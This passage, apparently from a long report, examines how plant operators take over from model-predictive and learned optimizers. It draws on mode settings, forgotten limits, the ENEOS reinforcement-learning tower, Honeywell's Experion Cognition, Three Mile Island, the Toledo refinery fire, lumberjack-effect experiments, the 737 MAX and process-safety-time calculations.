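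Blevins also distinguishes the target mode, which the operator requested, from the actual mode, and the choice about returning depends on this distinction. With "normal return", the target mode stays the same, so the loop can go back to the optimizer's setpoints by itself when the signal recovers. With "no return", the target mode changes too, and someone has to put the loop back. An operator who expects one setting when the loop has the other could be wrong about what is controlling the valve.

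Other manufacturers offer similar choices. Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings* let an engineer decide whether a faulty loop holds its last output or goes to a preset one. The options in the *UDC3200 Universal Digital Controller Operator Manual* (2008) include manual control at the same output, manual control at a failsafe output, and automatic control at the last setpoint. Two loops on the same unit could therefore respond differently to the same server failure if their settings differ.

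Designers try to avoid a jolt when an operator takes over. In the control system described in *Section 8 Operation Examples*, the manual output follows the automatic one, so the valve does not jump when the operator presses the manual button. The operator then starts from the controller's last output, which may be a poor value to hold.

MPC plans several moves ahead and carries them out one cycle at a time. To warm a column quickly, it might raise the steam flow above its final value and plan to lower it a few minutes later. If the MPC server stops in between, the steam flow loop holds the high flow. On Air France 447, thrust lock similarly held the engines at a power setting meant for slowing down.

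A setpoint that was right when the server stopped can also become wrong. The basic loop still holds its flow or temperature, but nothing adjusts the setpoint when the feed changes or rain cools the column. The optimizer had been making those corrections, often every minute, and the operator now has to take over without having seen most of them.

A basic control loop can create the same kind of trap without an optimizer above it. *A complex DCS quandary* (2024), a column in the process engineering trade magazine *Control*, describes a fired heater during a plant startup. The heater's temperature rose above the control loop's valid range, so the loop switched to manual and held its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising. Nobody noticed the mode change, and the heater nearly burned.

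The rule behind this is sensible because a temperature sensor can fail and read far too high, and a loop that acts on that reading will cut the fuel for no reason. But the loop had only a very high reading, which could also have come from a heater that really was too hot.

The magazine traces the behaviour to a setting called "use uncertain as good". Newer instruments mark a reading as uncertain when it leaves the configured range, even if it is accurate, and the loop treats it as bad unless an engineer has turned the setting on. It is off by default, so replacing a 1999 instrument with a 2024 one can introduce a mode change that the operators have never seen. The state-machine method used on autopilots could find such a change on paper if the analyst included the setting.

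### Limits from an earlier shift

Operators also inherit the limits that earlier shifts set on the controller. Boder's refinery operators had narrowed so many of them that the optimizer could hardly move. Elnawawi and colleagues describe a more innocent cause, in which somebody tightens a limit to work around a failed instrument or a local problem. The problem can take days or weeks to clear, and by then people may have forgotten to restore the limit.

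Each forgotten limit restricts the controller and can push the optimum to a different corner. Suppose someone capped T at 2 in the invented column while the purity analyser was broken, then forgot to remove the cap. The optimizer settles at T = 2 and R = 4, for an extra profit of $100 per hour instead of $160. The product is much purer than it needs to be, and the column is still about to flood. An operator who took over at that point might reasonably look for a fault in the column, because the old cap that caused this is only visible on a settings page.

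Narrow limits do help with takeover, because an optimizer that can only move within a small window around the region operators run by hand will leave the plant in a state they know. But narrow limits also give up the profit that justified buying the optimizer.

Some variables may already be outside their limits. MPC never moves an input past its limit, but it can let a measured variable exceed its limit when it can't satisfy them all. It then drops the least important limits, using a ranking that engineers set beforehand. An operator who takes over during an upset may see a temperature over its limit and not know that the controller allowed this in order to meet a more important limit.

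Finding out why a large controller is not working properly can take a long time. At the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia, the controller for the catalytic cracker has more than 100 variables. Each has a measurement, a target and two limits, so someone might need to look at over 400 trends.

### Why operators switch optimizers off

Many takeovers happen because an operator decides to switch the controller off. Boder writes that operators have the final say on most sites. Companies usually put MPC in a separate layer above the basic loops partly to give operators that freedom.

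Sometimes the controller is at fault, for example because its model is out of date or because it lacks a limit that the operators care about. Operators also switch off a controller that is working correctly if they can't see why it is doing something. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) observed that operators quickly adjust or shut off a controller when it pushes towards limits that seem illogical to them.

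An operator learns what a valve does by moving it while everything else stays still. When the controller is holding several other limits, moving the same valve can have the opposite overall effect, so the controller may open a valve that the operator would have closed. Such moves are fairly common because of the mathematics of holding several limits at once.

Training gaps add to the problem. Boder has met operators who were on a long break when the engineer trained their shift, and others who usually worked outside and were covering for somebody in the control room. Boder thinks it quite reasonable for these operators to switch the controller off. Operators also tend to switch off a large controller completely instead of isolating the part causing trouble, and some prefer to run the unit themselves.

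The *Oil & Gas Journal* article cited a Shell survey in which advanced controllers ran 86% of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants that found 77%. On a plant that runs all year, the controller would be off for about 51 days at the first rate and 84 at the second. The numbers are two decades old, but they suggest that many operators were getting much more manual practice than airline pilots do.

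The practice was probably uneven, because an average of 86% can include some controllers that hardly ever stop and others that people have abandoned. Operators would then have the least practice on the units where the optimizer works best. Time in manual also gives little practice at the corner, since most operators would presumably move back to their usual region first.

An operator can choose when to switch off a controller if the plant is running steadily, but other takeovers come during a major disturbance, when Boder expects operators to go back to manual. McCormick likewise said that MPC is not designed for abnormal situations. Control's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) reports that Honeywell's Colin Hams told a 2026 conference that manual interventions can rise from a few per hour to hundreds in such periods, while an operator can actively follow only three to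 five items. Hams was promoting a product for this problem, and the article gives no source for the figures.

Some sites let operators turn the controller on or off but lock most of its limits. Locking the limits prevents clamping and, according to Boder, forces engineers to fix the real problem when operators give up on the controller, but it also rules out the gradual takeover that Boder saw at the refinery.

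### What changes when the optimizer has learned its policy

An engineer can work out why an MPC controller has put the plant at a particular point by listing the limits the plant is currently at, which Elnawawi and colleagues call the "active constraint set". When engineers commission a controller, they pair each important variable with the input that should normally control it. If the active set later differs from those pairs, they know where to start looking. An operator needs some training to use the list.

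A learned optimizer may have no list of limits for an operator to read. Its policy converts readings into actions, and a limit may have entered the policy only as a penalty during training. Engineers can still put fixed, readable limits around the policy, as Google did for its cooling system. But the policy may keep the plant well inside those limits for reasons that nobody wrote down. It may also run the plant in conditions that no operator has tried, especially if it trained in a simulator.

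The best documented case in chemical production is a butadiene purification tower at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Control (2026) reports the company's account, given at a conference held by Yokogawa, which supplied the AI. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional control, including MPC-type systems, had not been able to automate the job.

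The companies trained the controller on a simulator built from plant data, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a score which actions work. Engineers then checked its behaviour and sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain what it did or see a clear energy saving. For about six months after that, the controller only made recommendations, and the operators reviewed them and typed in the settings they accepted.

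The AI controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. The system then went into routine use and had been running for more than four years by 2026. Fixed rules limit its actions, the existing alarms and safety interlocks still work, and operators can stop it at any time. Over the first year, the system used about 40% less steam than manual control had.

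The six months of recommendations probably prepared the operators better to take over than the 35 days did. During those months the operators set the valves by hand to the points the AI had chosen, so they learned how the tower behaves there. But outdoor temperatures at the plant vary by about 40°C over the year, and six months cannot have covered all of the seasons. Operators who joined later would have missed that practice.

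A record without takeovers shows that the operators rarely needed to take over, at least during those 35 days, but not whether they could have. In the four years since, the system reportedly ran through shutdowns and maintenance without problems related to the model. The account does not give the number of takeovers in that period or describe how any of them went.

The long record may even have made a takeover harder. The AI now adjusts the valves every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 times in a year of continuous running. When Yokogawa (2022) announced the test, it listed as a safety benefit that highly experienced operators no longer had to control the tower by hand around the clock. It also said the companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned, but did not describe the plan.

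Yokogawa also sponsored the 2026 article, so both accounts of the tower come through the company that sells the technology. The dates and steps of the deployment are specific enough to be credible. An independent account would be more useful on the problems, such as how often operators rejected a recommendation and what they did when they stopped the AI. Operators also have only two valves to take back, so the tower is a small test compared with a catalytic cracker.

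### What Honeywell's system leaves to operators at Borouge

ENEOS used AI for a routine job that people had been doing by hand. Honeywell is now selling a system for dealing with abnormal situations, which MPC leaves to people. Its chief executive, Vimal Kapur, argues that operators of refineries and other complex sites can no longer keep up with the exceptions, and he proposes more AI as the remedy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*).

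Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, in June after a live proof of concept at the petrochemical company Borouge's complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. According to the announcement, the system makes recommendations and some automated decisions, lets each operator cover a wider area, and helps less experienced operators perform like veterans.

Borouge said in its own announcement that the results indicated potential efficiency gains of up to 20% and a 20% cut in downtime. It did not say what the operators did during the trial. The two announcements do not specify which decisions the system made by itself at Ruwais, or whether anyone had to overrule it.

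Honeywell's descriptions of the product give a better idea of what operators still do, though the trial may have differed. In Control's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user’s elbow* (2026), Honeywell's Graeme Laycock says users can pause the system, review what it proposes and decide whether it may act. According to Hams, plant experts check every response in advance, so the AI does not generate new ones while the plant is running. The operator is left to supervise a larger area, approve or stop actions, and handle whatever the experts did not foresee.

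That last job is the one Bainbridge described, and it would now fall to people with less experience. The system could let them draw on a veteran's knowledge in every situation the experts had covered. In other situations, they would have neither a prepared response nor years of practice.

If a sensor drifts while its reading still looks normal, the system can automatically replace the reading with a calculated value and keep the process steady. This could prevent an accident like the one that nearly happened to the fired heater. But an operator who then takes over needs to know that they are relying on a calculated value instead of a measurement.

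Honeywell says that in several pilot projects the system predicted alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead. How useful that is depends on how quickly the plant can reach a limit and on who gets the warning first. If the software uses most of that time on a response that fails, the operator takes over with only the remaining time to act.

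## Do plant operators fail in the ways that pilots do?

Plant operators do fail in some of the same ways. In the accidents at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the BP-Husky Toledo refinery in 2022, operators held false beliefs about their equipment, explained away readings that contradicted those beliefs, and faced more alarms than anyone could read. But neither accident involved an automatic controller suddenly shutting off and leaving a person to steady the plant from second to second. Both unfolded over hours, and operators chose some of the most damaging actions themselves.

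### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so its cooling water grew hotter and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened, as it should have, and the reactor shut itself down eight seconds after the first pump stopped. The valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open and let out cooling water for two hours and 22 minutes.

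The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone off. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only the command sent to the valve. Nothing on the panel showed the valve's actual position. The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open the year before.

Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators were watching the water level rise in the pressurizer, a tank that uses a cushion of steam at the top to control the pressure of the whole cooling system. Their training had taught them never to let the system fill completely, because the pressure then becomes hard to control. After about two and a half minutes, one of them switched off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

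The level kept rising, but soon this was because the water in the reactor had started to boil as the pressure fell. The steam pushed water out of the reactor into the pressurizer, so the pressurizer looked full while the reactor was emptying.

About 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, or an average of 320 gallons a minute. The emergency pumps could have replaced three times that amount at full flow, but they replaced less than a third of it at the reduced flow. The Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

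The crew had several clues that the relief valve was open. The pipe below it reached 285°F, and under one of the plant's procedures 200°F was a sign of an open valve. But the pipe had been running hot for some time because of a slight leak, and the shift supervisor attributed the extra heat to the valve's brief opening at the start. Water collected in the sump of the reactor building. Later the main coolant pumps shook violently because they were pumping steam as well as water.

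George Kunder, who ran technical support for the reactor, arrived after about 45 minutes. He had never seen a high pressurizer level together with low pressure. In Landman's terms, he noticed the mismatch, but neither he nor the crew found a new frame that explained it.

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the panel could not separate the important ones from the rest. The printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind.

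Someone finally closed a backup valve at 6:22. One operator, Edward Frederick, testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, but also that the crew had run out of other ideas. If the supervisor did suggest it, he may have seen the problem more easily because he did not share the crew's explanation for it. The captain of Air France 447 was also new to the problem when he came in, but he had less than three minutes before the aircraft hit the sea.

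### Toledo

The fire at the Toledo refinery on 20 September 2022 killed two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, traces the fire's origins to the previous evening, when an operator partly closed a water valve by hand to send more water to another unit. Water then built up in a drum until it spilled into the naphtha, a light, very flammable liquid. Before a recent maintenance shutdown, the drum's water gauge would have read 100% at that point. The new gauge read 69%, and nobody had told the operators about the difference.

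The water upset the equipment downstream. By the next morning a relief valve was opening and closing so violently that it shook a small pipe loose, and operators shut down the unit that processed the naphtha. The distillation tower that produced the naphtha kept running, but only one pipeline was left to carry it to storage. That pipeline was enough in normal operation but not during an upset, and the tower exceeded its pressure limit 11 times that day.

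In the afternoon, managers and engineers discussed shutting the tower down or circulating its oil without adding more, but decided against both. One of them summarized the meeting in an email but never sent it, and the CSB found no sign that the night shift received the guidance. The night coordinator told investigators that he had "never seen it operate like that". He had inherited an unfamiliar operating point, as an operator taking over from an optimizer might, although here a series of breakdowns had produced it.

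Soon after the night shift took over, an operator decided that the tower was getting too much light crude oil, which yields more naphtha than heavy crude. Light crude made up about a third of the feed, and the operator cut it off within about 14 minutes. Another pump automatically sped up to keep the total flow constant, so heavy crude abruptly replaced it. The change reached the tower about 40 minutes later, and the naphtha drum went from 47% to 89% full in five minutes.

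An operator then opened a valve to send naphtha to a gas plant that was out of service, hoping to store it there and avoid tripping a compressor. He did not know that the day shift had closed the valve at the bottom of the tower that received it. The refinery considered the gas plant "in bypass", but gas could still flow through it as well as around it. Once the tower filled, naphtha ran through a gas line into the drum that supplied fuel gas to the refinery's furnaces.

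Outside operators started draining that drum. It usually collected a mixture of water and amine, a chemical that removes hydrogen sulphide from gas, and several of them thought this was what they were draining. One of the drum's level gauges could have told them otherwise. It works out the level from the weight of the liquid, assuming a density close to that of water:

indicated level = true level × (actual density ÷ assumed density)

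The first gauge calculated the level using a density of 0.998 relative to water, but naphtha's is about 0.72, so the gauge would read 72% with naphtha covering the whole measured height. It levelled off at about 67%, while the other two gauges showed the drum full. That disagreement pointed to naphtha, and the refinery has since added an alarm for when the gauges disagree in this way. When the workers opened a drain at the first gauge, its reading fell to zero, as if the drum were emptying.

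The brothers also opened valves that released naphtha onto the ground, and the vapour caught fire at 6:46 p.m. A control room operator traced the liquid to the gas plant at 7:04 and closed the valve, 83 minutes after opening it.

The control room had recorded 3,712 alarms in 12 hours, or about 52 every ten minutes. Under industry guidance, one operator can handle at most about ten in ten minutes. An operator radioed the workers outside six or seven minutes after the high-level alarm on the fuel gas drum sounded, and the console produced 55 alarms in that time.

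The CSB thinks that with fewer alarms, the operators might have found the source of the liquid and stopped it. This is plausible, but fewer alarms would not have shown them which valves the day shift had closed or that the gas plant was still connected to the fuel system. The refinery also had no written instructions for a high level in the fuel gas drum.

### What the plants had in common with the cockpits

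| Mechanism known from aviation | Three Mile Island | Toledo |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about the equipment | Relief valve closed, plenty of water in the reactor | Gas plant isolated, water and amine in the drum |
| Surprise | Pressure and level moving in opposite directions | An arrangement of units that the coordinator had never seen |
| Startle | Possible, but the first actions were correct | No direct evidence |
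| Overload | Over 100 alarms within minutes | Too many alarms for nearly 12 hours |
| Fixation | On the pressurizer level | Probably on draining the drum instead of finding the source |
| Sudden loss of automatic control | No; the emergency pumps started by themselves | No; operators had put more and more in manual |

The operators' false beliefs resemble mode confusion but do not quite fit the definition, because a valve position is not a setting that determines how an automatic system responds. The gas plant case comes closest. Its operators drew the wrong conclusion from "in bypass", a label for an arrangement of valves, much as the Asiana pilot could have done from the word HOLD. A state machine could represent both cases if the analyst included the gas line that stayed open.

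The evidence for startle is the weakest. The operators at Three Mile Island responded to the first alarms quickly and as trained. They took the action that damaged the core minutes later, following a rule they had learned. On Toledo, the CSB quotes general guidance that sudden danger can startle people into the wrong action, but it gives no evidence that this happened to any particular operator. One operator said he felt "very overwhelmed", but that was in the evening, after a day of upsets.

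Operators at Toledo may not have been surprised enough. One regarded the evening's events as a "normal upset" that the team could handle. That might have been a reasonable view of any single event, but it didn't account for how much the other events had already reduced the team's options. A pilot who doubts a stall warning because earlier ones were harmless makes a similar mistake.

At Three Mile Island, operators throttled emergency pumps that the automation had correctly started, whereas on Air France 447 the automation had disconnected before the pilot made his mistake. Designing a plant only to prevent an accident like Air France 447 might mean giving people more control, which could make an accident like Three Mile Island more likely. Keeping the pumps running at Three Mile Island would have required either a rule against throttling them or a better way to judge how much water was in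 the reactor.

Earlier incidents show that these were not just the mistakes of unusually poor operators. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox, and operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps when the pressurizer level rose. There were no serious consequences because they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was running at only 9% power. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could damage the fuel. Neither the company nor the regulator passed the lesson on to other plants before the accident.

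Toledo had a similar incident in 2019. An operator opened the same valve to the gas plant when the naphtha drum was too full, and naphtha reached the fuel gas drum. That time the operators closed the valve before the liquid got to the furnaces. The refinery did not add a device to shut the valve automatically.

In both pairs of incidents, different people made the same mistake, and the outcome depended on how quickly they stopped the flow. This repetition is evidence that the design and training invited the mistake. The evidence that they invited the sustained climb on Air France 447 is weaker, because no other crew in the BEA's sample of A330 flights climbed that way.

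Two accidents cannot show how common any of these mechanisms is. Investigators also know how each accident ended, which makes a missed clue look more obvious than it was to operators watching hundreds of readings. Neither accident began with a handover from an optimizer, so they are better evidence of how operators behave in an unfamiliar plant state than of how they take over from a controller.

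### Experiments with operators

Most of the published groundwork on operators working with MPC concerns what the screens should show. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) analysed the operators' job step by step, found that the existing displays relied on tables of numbers, and designed a system to help operators make decisions with the controller. A table gives operators the value of each variable, but they have to work out for themselves which limits are holding the process where it is.

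Ranjan and Kaisare, at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, built their simulated plant to study such problems under controlled conditions. It has nine measurements and nine control valves. A volunteer runs it from a screen like those in a real control room, while the researchers can introduce disturbances and break parts of the process or its automation. A second screen shows what the MPC controller is doing, again as a table.

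The software records every keystroke, mouse movement and click. The researchers can also add electrodes that record brain activity, or eye tracking, which could show whether an operator looked at the controller's screen before switching it off. Operators often switch controllers off because they don't understand a move, and this set-up could distinguish those cases from ones where they understand the move but distrust it. The 2020 conference abstract describes the equipment but gives no results, so it doesn't show how well operators take over.

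### Does more automation make failures worse?

The main dispute about whether laboratory findings apply to plants concerns the "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. The more of a task a system automates, the better people perform and the less work they have while it functions properly, but the worse they perform when it fails, because they have lost track of what is going on.

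In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe how they tested the idea in 2014. DOA stands for degree of automation, or how much of the task the system does. They combined 18 studies that varied the degree of automation and measured performance on the automated task. Each study also had to measure either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness before the failure, meaning how well a person knows what is happening. More automation went with better routine performance and a lighter workload, but also with worse performance after a failure and less situation awareness. They acknowledge that few of these studies used real operators in complex settings, because hardly any such data existed at the time.

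Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among licensed nuclear crews. The crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant and its control room. A computerized system guided them through tests of the plant's pressure relief system. They worked by hand in one condition and with three different degrees of automation in the others. In some runs a relief valve failed to close, as one did in the Three Mile Island accident.

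Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction. The experiment did not find the expected drop in workload or worse handling of the failure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be careful about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, because the valve failed while the computerized procedures kept working. Good automation that doesn't fail might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and more of it might help more. To test the effect, the researchers would have had to make the procedures themselves stop working or give wrong advice.

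They also objected that the measure of awareness asked crews how important various plant readings were, not what the readings were at the time. The accident at Three Mile Island shows that an operator can know a valve's position is crucial and still be wrong about whether it is open. So despite the simulator result, the crews with more automation may have known less about the actual state of the plant.

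Two of their objections concern what the experiment could detect. It had no measure of routine performance, so nobody could compare the benefits of automation with its costs. It may also have used too few crews, with eight in each arrangement of the conditions. As a rough guide, an experiment that compares the same crews in two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × s ÷ √n

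where n is the number of crews and s is the standard deviation of the difference from crew to crew. With eight crews, the difference has to be about as large as s. A smaller but still important loss of performance could easily go unnoticed, so finding no effect is weak evidence that there is none.

The crews' answers to questions about being "out of the loop", or having lost touch with the process, showed a statistically reliable trend in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these answers less weight because the performance measures showed no such effect. Wickens and colleagues thought they deserved more weight because they addressed the question most directly. But people can be wrong about how well they would cope, so the answers are better evidence of how the job felt than of how a takeover would have gone.

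In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether the existing performance data could support design decisions in complex workplaces. Their later paper, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), argues that defining "failure" too narrowly or too broadly limits what theories of human performance can explain, and it uses three aviation events to challenge the narrow definitions.

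Their point about definitions matters in a plant. When a process moves towards a limit, the operator usually doesn't know whether a valve has stuck, a sensor has drifted or the controller's model is wrong, and has to bring the process under control before finding out. A theory that applies only when the controller itself breaks would cover a small part of that job. But even with a wider definition of failure, the 2020 experiment can't show how crews perform when their assistant misleads them.

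The laboratory studies and the nuclear experiment partly tested different things. The laboratory studies suggest that people cope badly when heavy automation fails, while the nuclear experiment suggests that automation does no obvious harm when it keeps working and the plant fails. In a takeover from an optimizer during a major upset, the plant is in trouble and the automation stops helping at the same time. The evidence so far does not justify assuming that professional experience removes the problem. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open.

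### What the 737 MAX adds

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor caused a function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The software did what its designers had specified, which shows how hard it can be to define an automation failure. Boeing had left MCAS out of pilots' training, so the crew of the first flight had no reason to suspect it.

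Jamieson and Skraaning, with Jeffrey Joe, have treated the crashes as operating experience with automation transparency, meaning how well an automatic system lets people see what it is doing and why. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) similarly argues that human factors specialists should focus mainly on how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, both when the automation breaks and when it works as designed but still contributes to an accident.

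Plant operators and pilots share at least one problem, which is that some automation can still act after they take manual control. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand, so switching off the autopilot still left automation that could move the aircraft's nose. An operator at Toledo recalled that almost everything was in manual by the evening, yet a pump had sped up by itself when somebody cut the light crude. An operator taking over from an optimizer therefore has to know which automatic functions are still running.

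The comparison is weaker in other respects. MCAS moved the tailplane directly, at low altitude, and each push brought the aircraft closer to the ground. An MPC controller usually changes setpoints within limits set by people, and operators know it exists and how to turn it off. The crashes are therefore stronger evidence about hidden functions acting on bad sensor readings than about optimizers in general.

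The evidence about taking over from a learned optimizer is indirect, because none of these accidents or experiments involved one and the ENEOS Materials trial had no takeovers. The nuclear experiment is only partly reassuring, because its computerized system followed procedures that the crews already knew, but a learned optimizer may keep a plant in operating conditions where nobody has run it by hand.

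In a closer test, a learned controller would run a simulated plant until the operators were used to it, then shut off without warning at an operating point it had chosen. A comparison group would lose the controller at an operating point they knew. Running the test with and without a simultaneous equipment fault would show how much of the difficulty comes from losing the controller and how much from the equipment fault.

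## How much time does an operator have, and is there a safe state to fall back on?

Most of the time, most plants change more slowly than aircraft and can be shut down, whereas a pilot cannot stop in mid-air. People who doubt that cockpit accidents have much to teach about running plants usually cite these differences. But there are important exceptions, and some depend on what the operator does after taking over.

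### Dividing the margin by the rate

The time a person has before the aircraft or plant reaches a limit is

time available = margin ÷ rate of approach to the limit

On Air France 447, the time available depended on how far the airspeed was above the speed that sets off the stall warning. In a climb, an aircraft whose thrust only equals its drag slows at a rate of g × climb rate ÷ speed. At the peak climb rate of 7,000 feet per minute (35.6 m/s) and a true airspeed of 237 m/s, that is 9.8 × 35.6 ÷ 237, or about 1.5 m/s every second. The aircraft had been cruising roughly 40 knots above the stall warning speed. If the 40 knots refers to displayed speed, it corresponds to about 35 m/s of true airspeed at that height, which the aircraft would lose in about 24 seconds.

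The crew had 46 seconds before the sustained stall warning because the climb took time to build up and the pilot flying lowered the nose for part of it. The BEA traced the climb, and so the shrinking margin to stall, mainly to the pilot's inputs; the fault itself did not impose this time limit.

The same division works for a tank. The drum and the small vessel in this table are invented, and the last row uses the Toledo readings from the evening of the fire.

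| Case | Margin | Rate of approach | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 at its peak climb rate | 35 m/s of airspeed | 1.5 m/s each second | 24 seconds |
| Drum | Room for 6 m³ | 12 m³ an hour more in than out | 30 minutes |
| Same drum, kept nearly full by an optimizer | Room for 1 m³ | 12 m³ an hour | 5 minutes |
| Small vessel | Room for 0.6 m³ | 60 m³ an hour | 36 seconds |
| Toledo naphtha drum at 89% full | 11 percentage points | 8.4 points a minute | About 80 seconds |

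A startle that impairs a person's performance for 30 seconds uses less than 2% of the time in the second row and most of it in the fourth. Startle therefore matters much less for the drum, even though the operator of either vessel could be just as frightened.

Process engineers call a version of this quantity the process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimated it for a distillation column in a para-xylene plant. They divided the gap between the alarm setting and the equipment's limit by the rate of change, then checked the answer in a dynamic simulation because real processes seldom change at a steady rate. The last column below shows the fastest average change that leaves an operator 20 minutes.

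| Simulated upset | Alarm | Limit | Fastest change that leaves 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condenser loses its refrigerant and the gas compressor heats up | 80°C | 120°C | 2°C a minute |
| The vapour outlet at the top of the column shuts | 0.9 bar | 5.3 bar | 0.22 bar a minute |
| The feed stops, a level sensor fails and the bottom valve opens fully | 20% level | 5% level | 0.75 points a minute |

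All three upsets developed much faster than this. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm with a human response could not count as protection against any of them.

### Compressor surge

A plant does have something that stalls. If the flow through a centrifugal compressor falls too far, the gas meets the vanes at the wrong angle and separates from them, as air does from a stalled wing. At still lower flow the compressor can no longer overcome the pressure at its own outlet, and gas runs backwards through it. Kurz, White and colleagues (2015), in *Surge Control and Dynamic Behavior for Centrifugal Gas Compressors*, explain that the reversal lowers the outlet pressure until the compressor can push forwards again, and then the cycle repeats. This is called surge, and engineers express the distance from it as

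surge margin = (present flow − flow at which surge begins) ÷ present flow

In the Control Global interview *Fine points of compressor surge control* (2016), the engineers Greg McMillan and Serge Staroselsky say that flow can reverse in less than 0.02 seconds during surge, and that a large machine goes through a full surge cycle every one to three seconds. Staroselsky advises never allowing three cycles within about 10 seconds, because repeated cycles damage bearings and seals. An automatic controller typically keeps a 10 to 15% margin from surge by opening a valve that recycles gas to the inlet. In an emergency, that valve has to open fully in under a second.

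Nobody expects an operator to prevent surge by hand, and the surge controller can keep working after the optimizer stops. Air France 447 lost its autopilot and its stall protection together. An operator who put the recycle valve in manual while the machine was close to surge would similarly have seconds to react and no protection.

### What the standards assume

When there is little time to respond, plant standards mostly avoid relying on people. The International Society of Automation, which publishes the alarm standard ISA-18.2, defines an alarm as a signal of a condition "requiring a timely response" (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, 2016, *Getting the most from your safety alarms*), but the definition gives no number of minutes. EEMUA, a British association of engineering users, defines operator response time as the time between the alarm and the moment when someone must act to prevent the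 consequences (*Operator Response Time*). The 2007 edition of its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, recommended at least 20 to 30 minutes for a safety alarm, according to Akintoye and Harrow. The fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, came out in 2024.

IEC 61511, the main standard for safety shutdown systems in the process industries, allows an operator who responds to an alarm to be part of such a system. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, applies the full standard only to alarms that cut a risk by a factor of more than 10. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), from the safety consultancy exida, suggests that operators can be credited with responding correctly 90% of the time, which cuts the risk by a factor of 10, if they have more than 20 minutes, ample indications and the right training, and someone is always watching the process.

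Nuclear regulators allow operators more time. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically for fast faults and to need no human help for about 30 minutes. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions out in the plant. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, explains that the 30 minutes is a design rule and was not derived by measuring how long operators need. The rule is based on the premise that people are most likely to make a mistake just after an event begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. ONR accepts shorter times for simple jobs. A crane driver, for example, is already in control, faces only a few possible faults and can deal with all of them by stopping.

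The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 to judge whether a response time is reasonable. Under this standard, a plant may rely on an operator's action only if one wrong manipulation would not take the plant outside its design requirements. The current version, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), sets out how to calculate and validate response times.

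The NRC applied such rules to the Salem plant in New Jersey, which had changed its emergency procedures to give operators 11.3 minutes to switch the reactor's emergency cooling to another water source after a small leak. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) reports that the plant lacked evidence that crews could do this within that time in the worst case, when a valve failed to close, and that its simulator could not reproduce that failure.

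The assumed error rates are conventions too. When the NRC considered automating more operator actions in 1982, it assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls would fail about once in 10,000 (*Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*). exida's figure for a chemical plant operator is one failure in 10. The tasks differ, but the tenfold gap between exida's figure and the NRC's early-period figure is a reason not to treat either as a measured rate for takeovers.

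All of these rules concern safety alarms and safety systems. Most also count time from the alarm, which may come well after the trouble began. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) divides the process safety time into the time before a trip and the time then left for the shutdown system to work. In the invented drum example, the operator may have little of the 30 minutes.

| Event | Room left in the drum | Minutes since the upset began |
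|---|---|---|
| The mismatch begins | 6 m³ | 0 |
| High-level alarm | 4 m³ | 10 |
| Automatic trip | 1 m³ | 25 |
| Overflow, if the trip fails | None | 30 |

The operator has 15 minutes to prevent the trip, which is less than EEMUA's minimum, even though the drum seemed to respond slowly. If the optimizer had already raised the level to the alarm setting, the first 10 minutes would not have been available.

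### Trips and the restarts that follow

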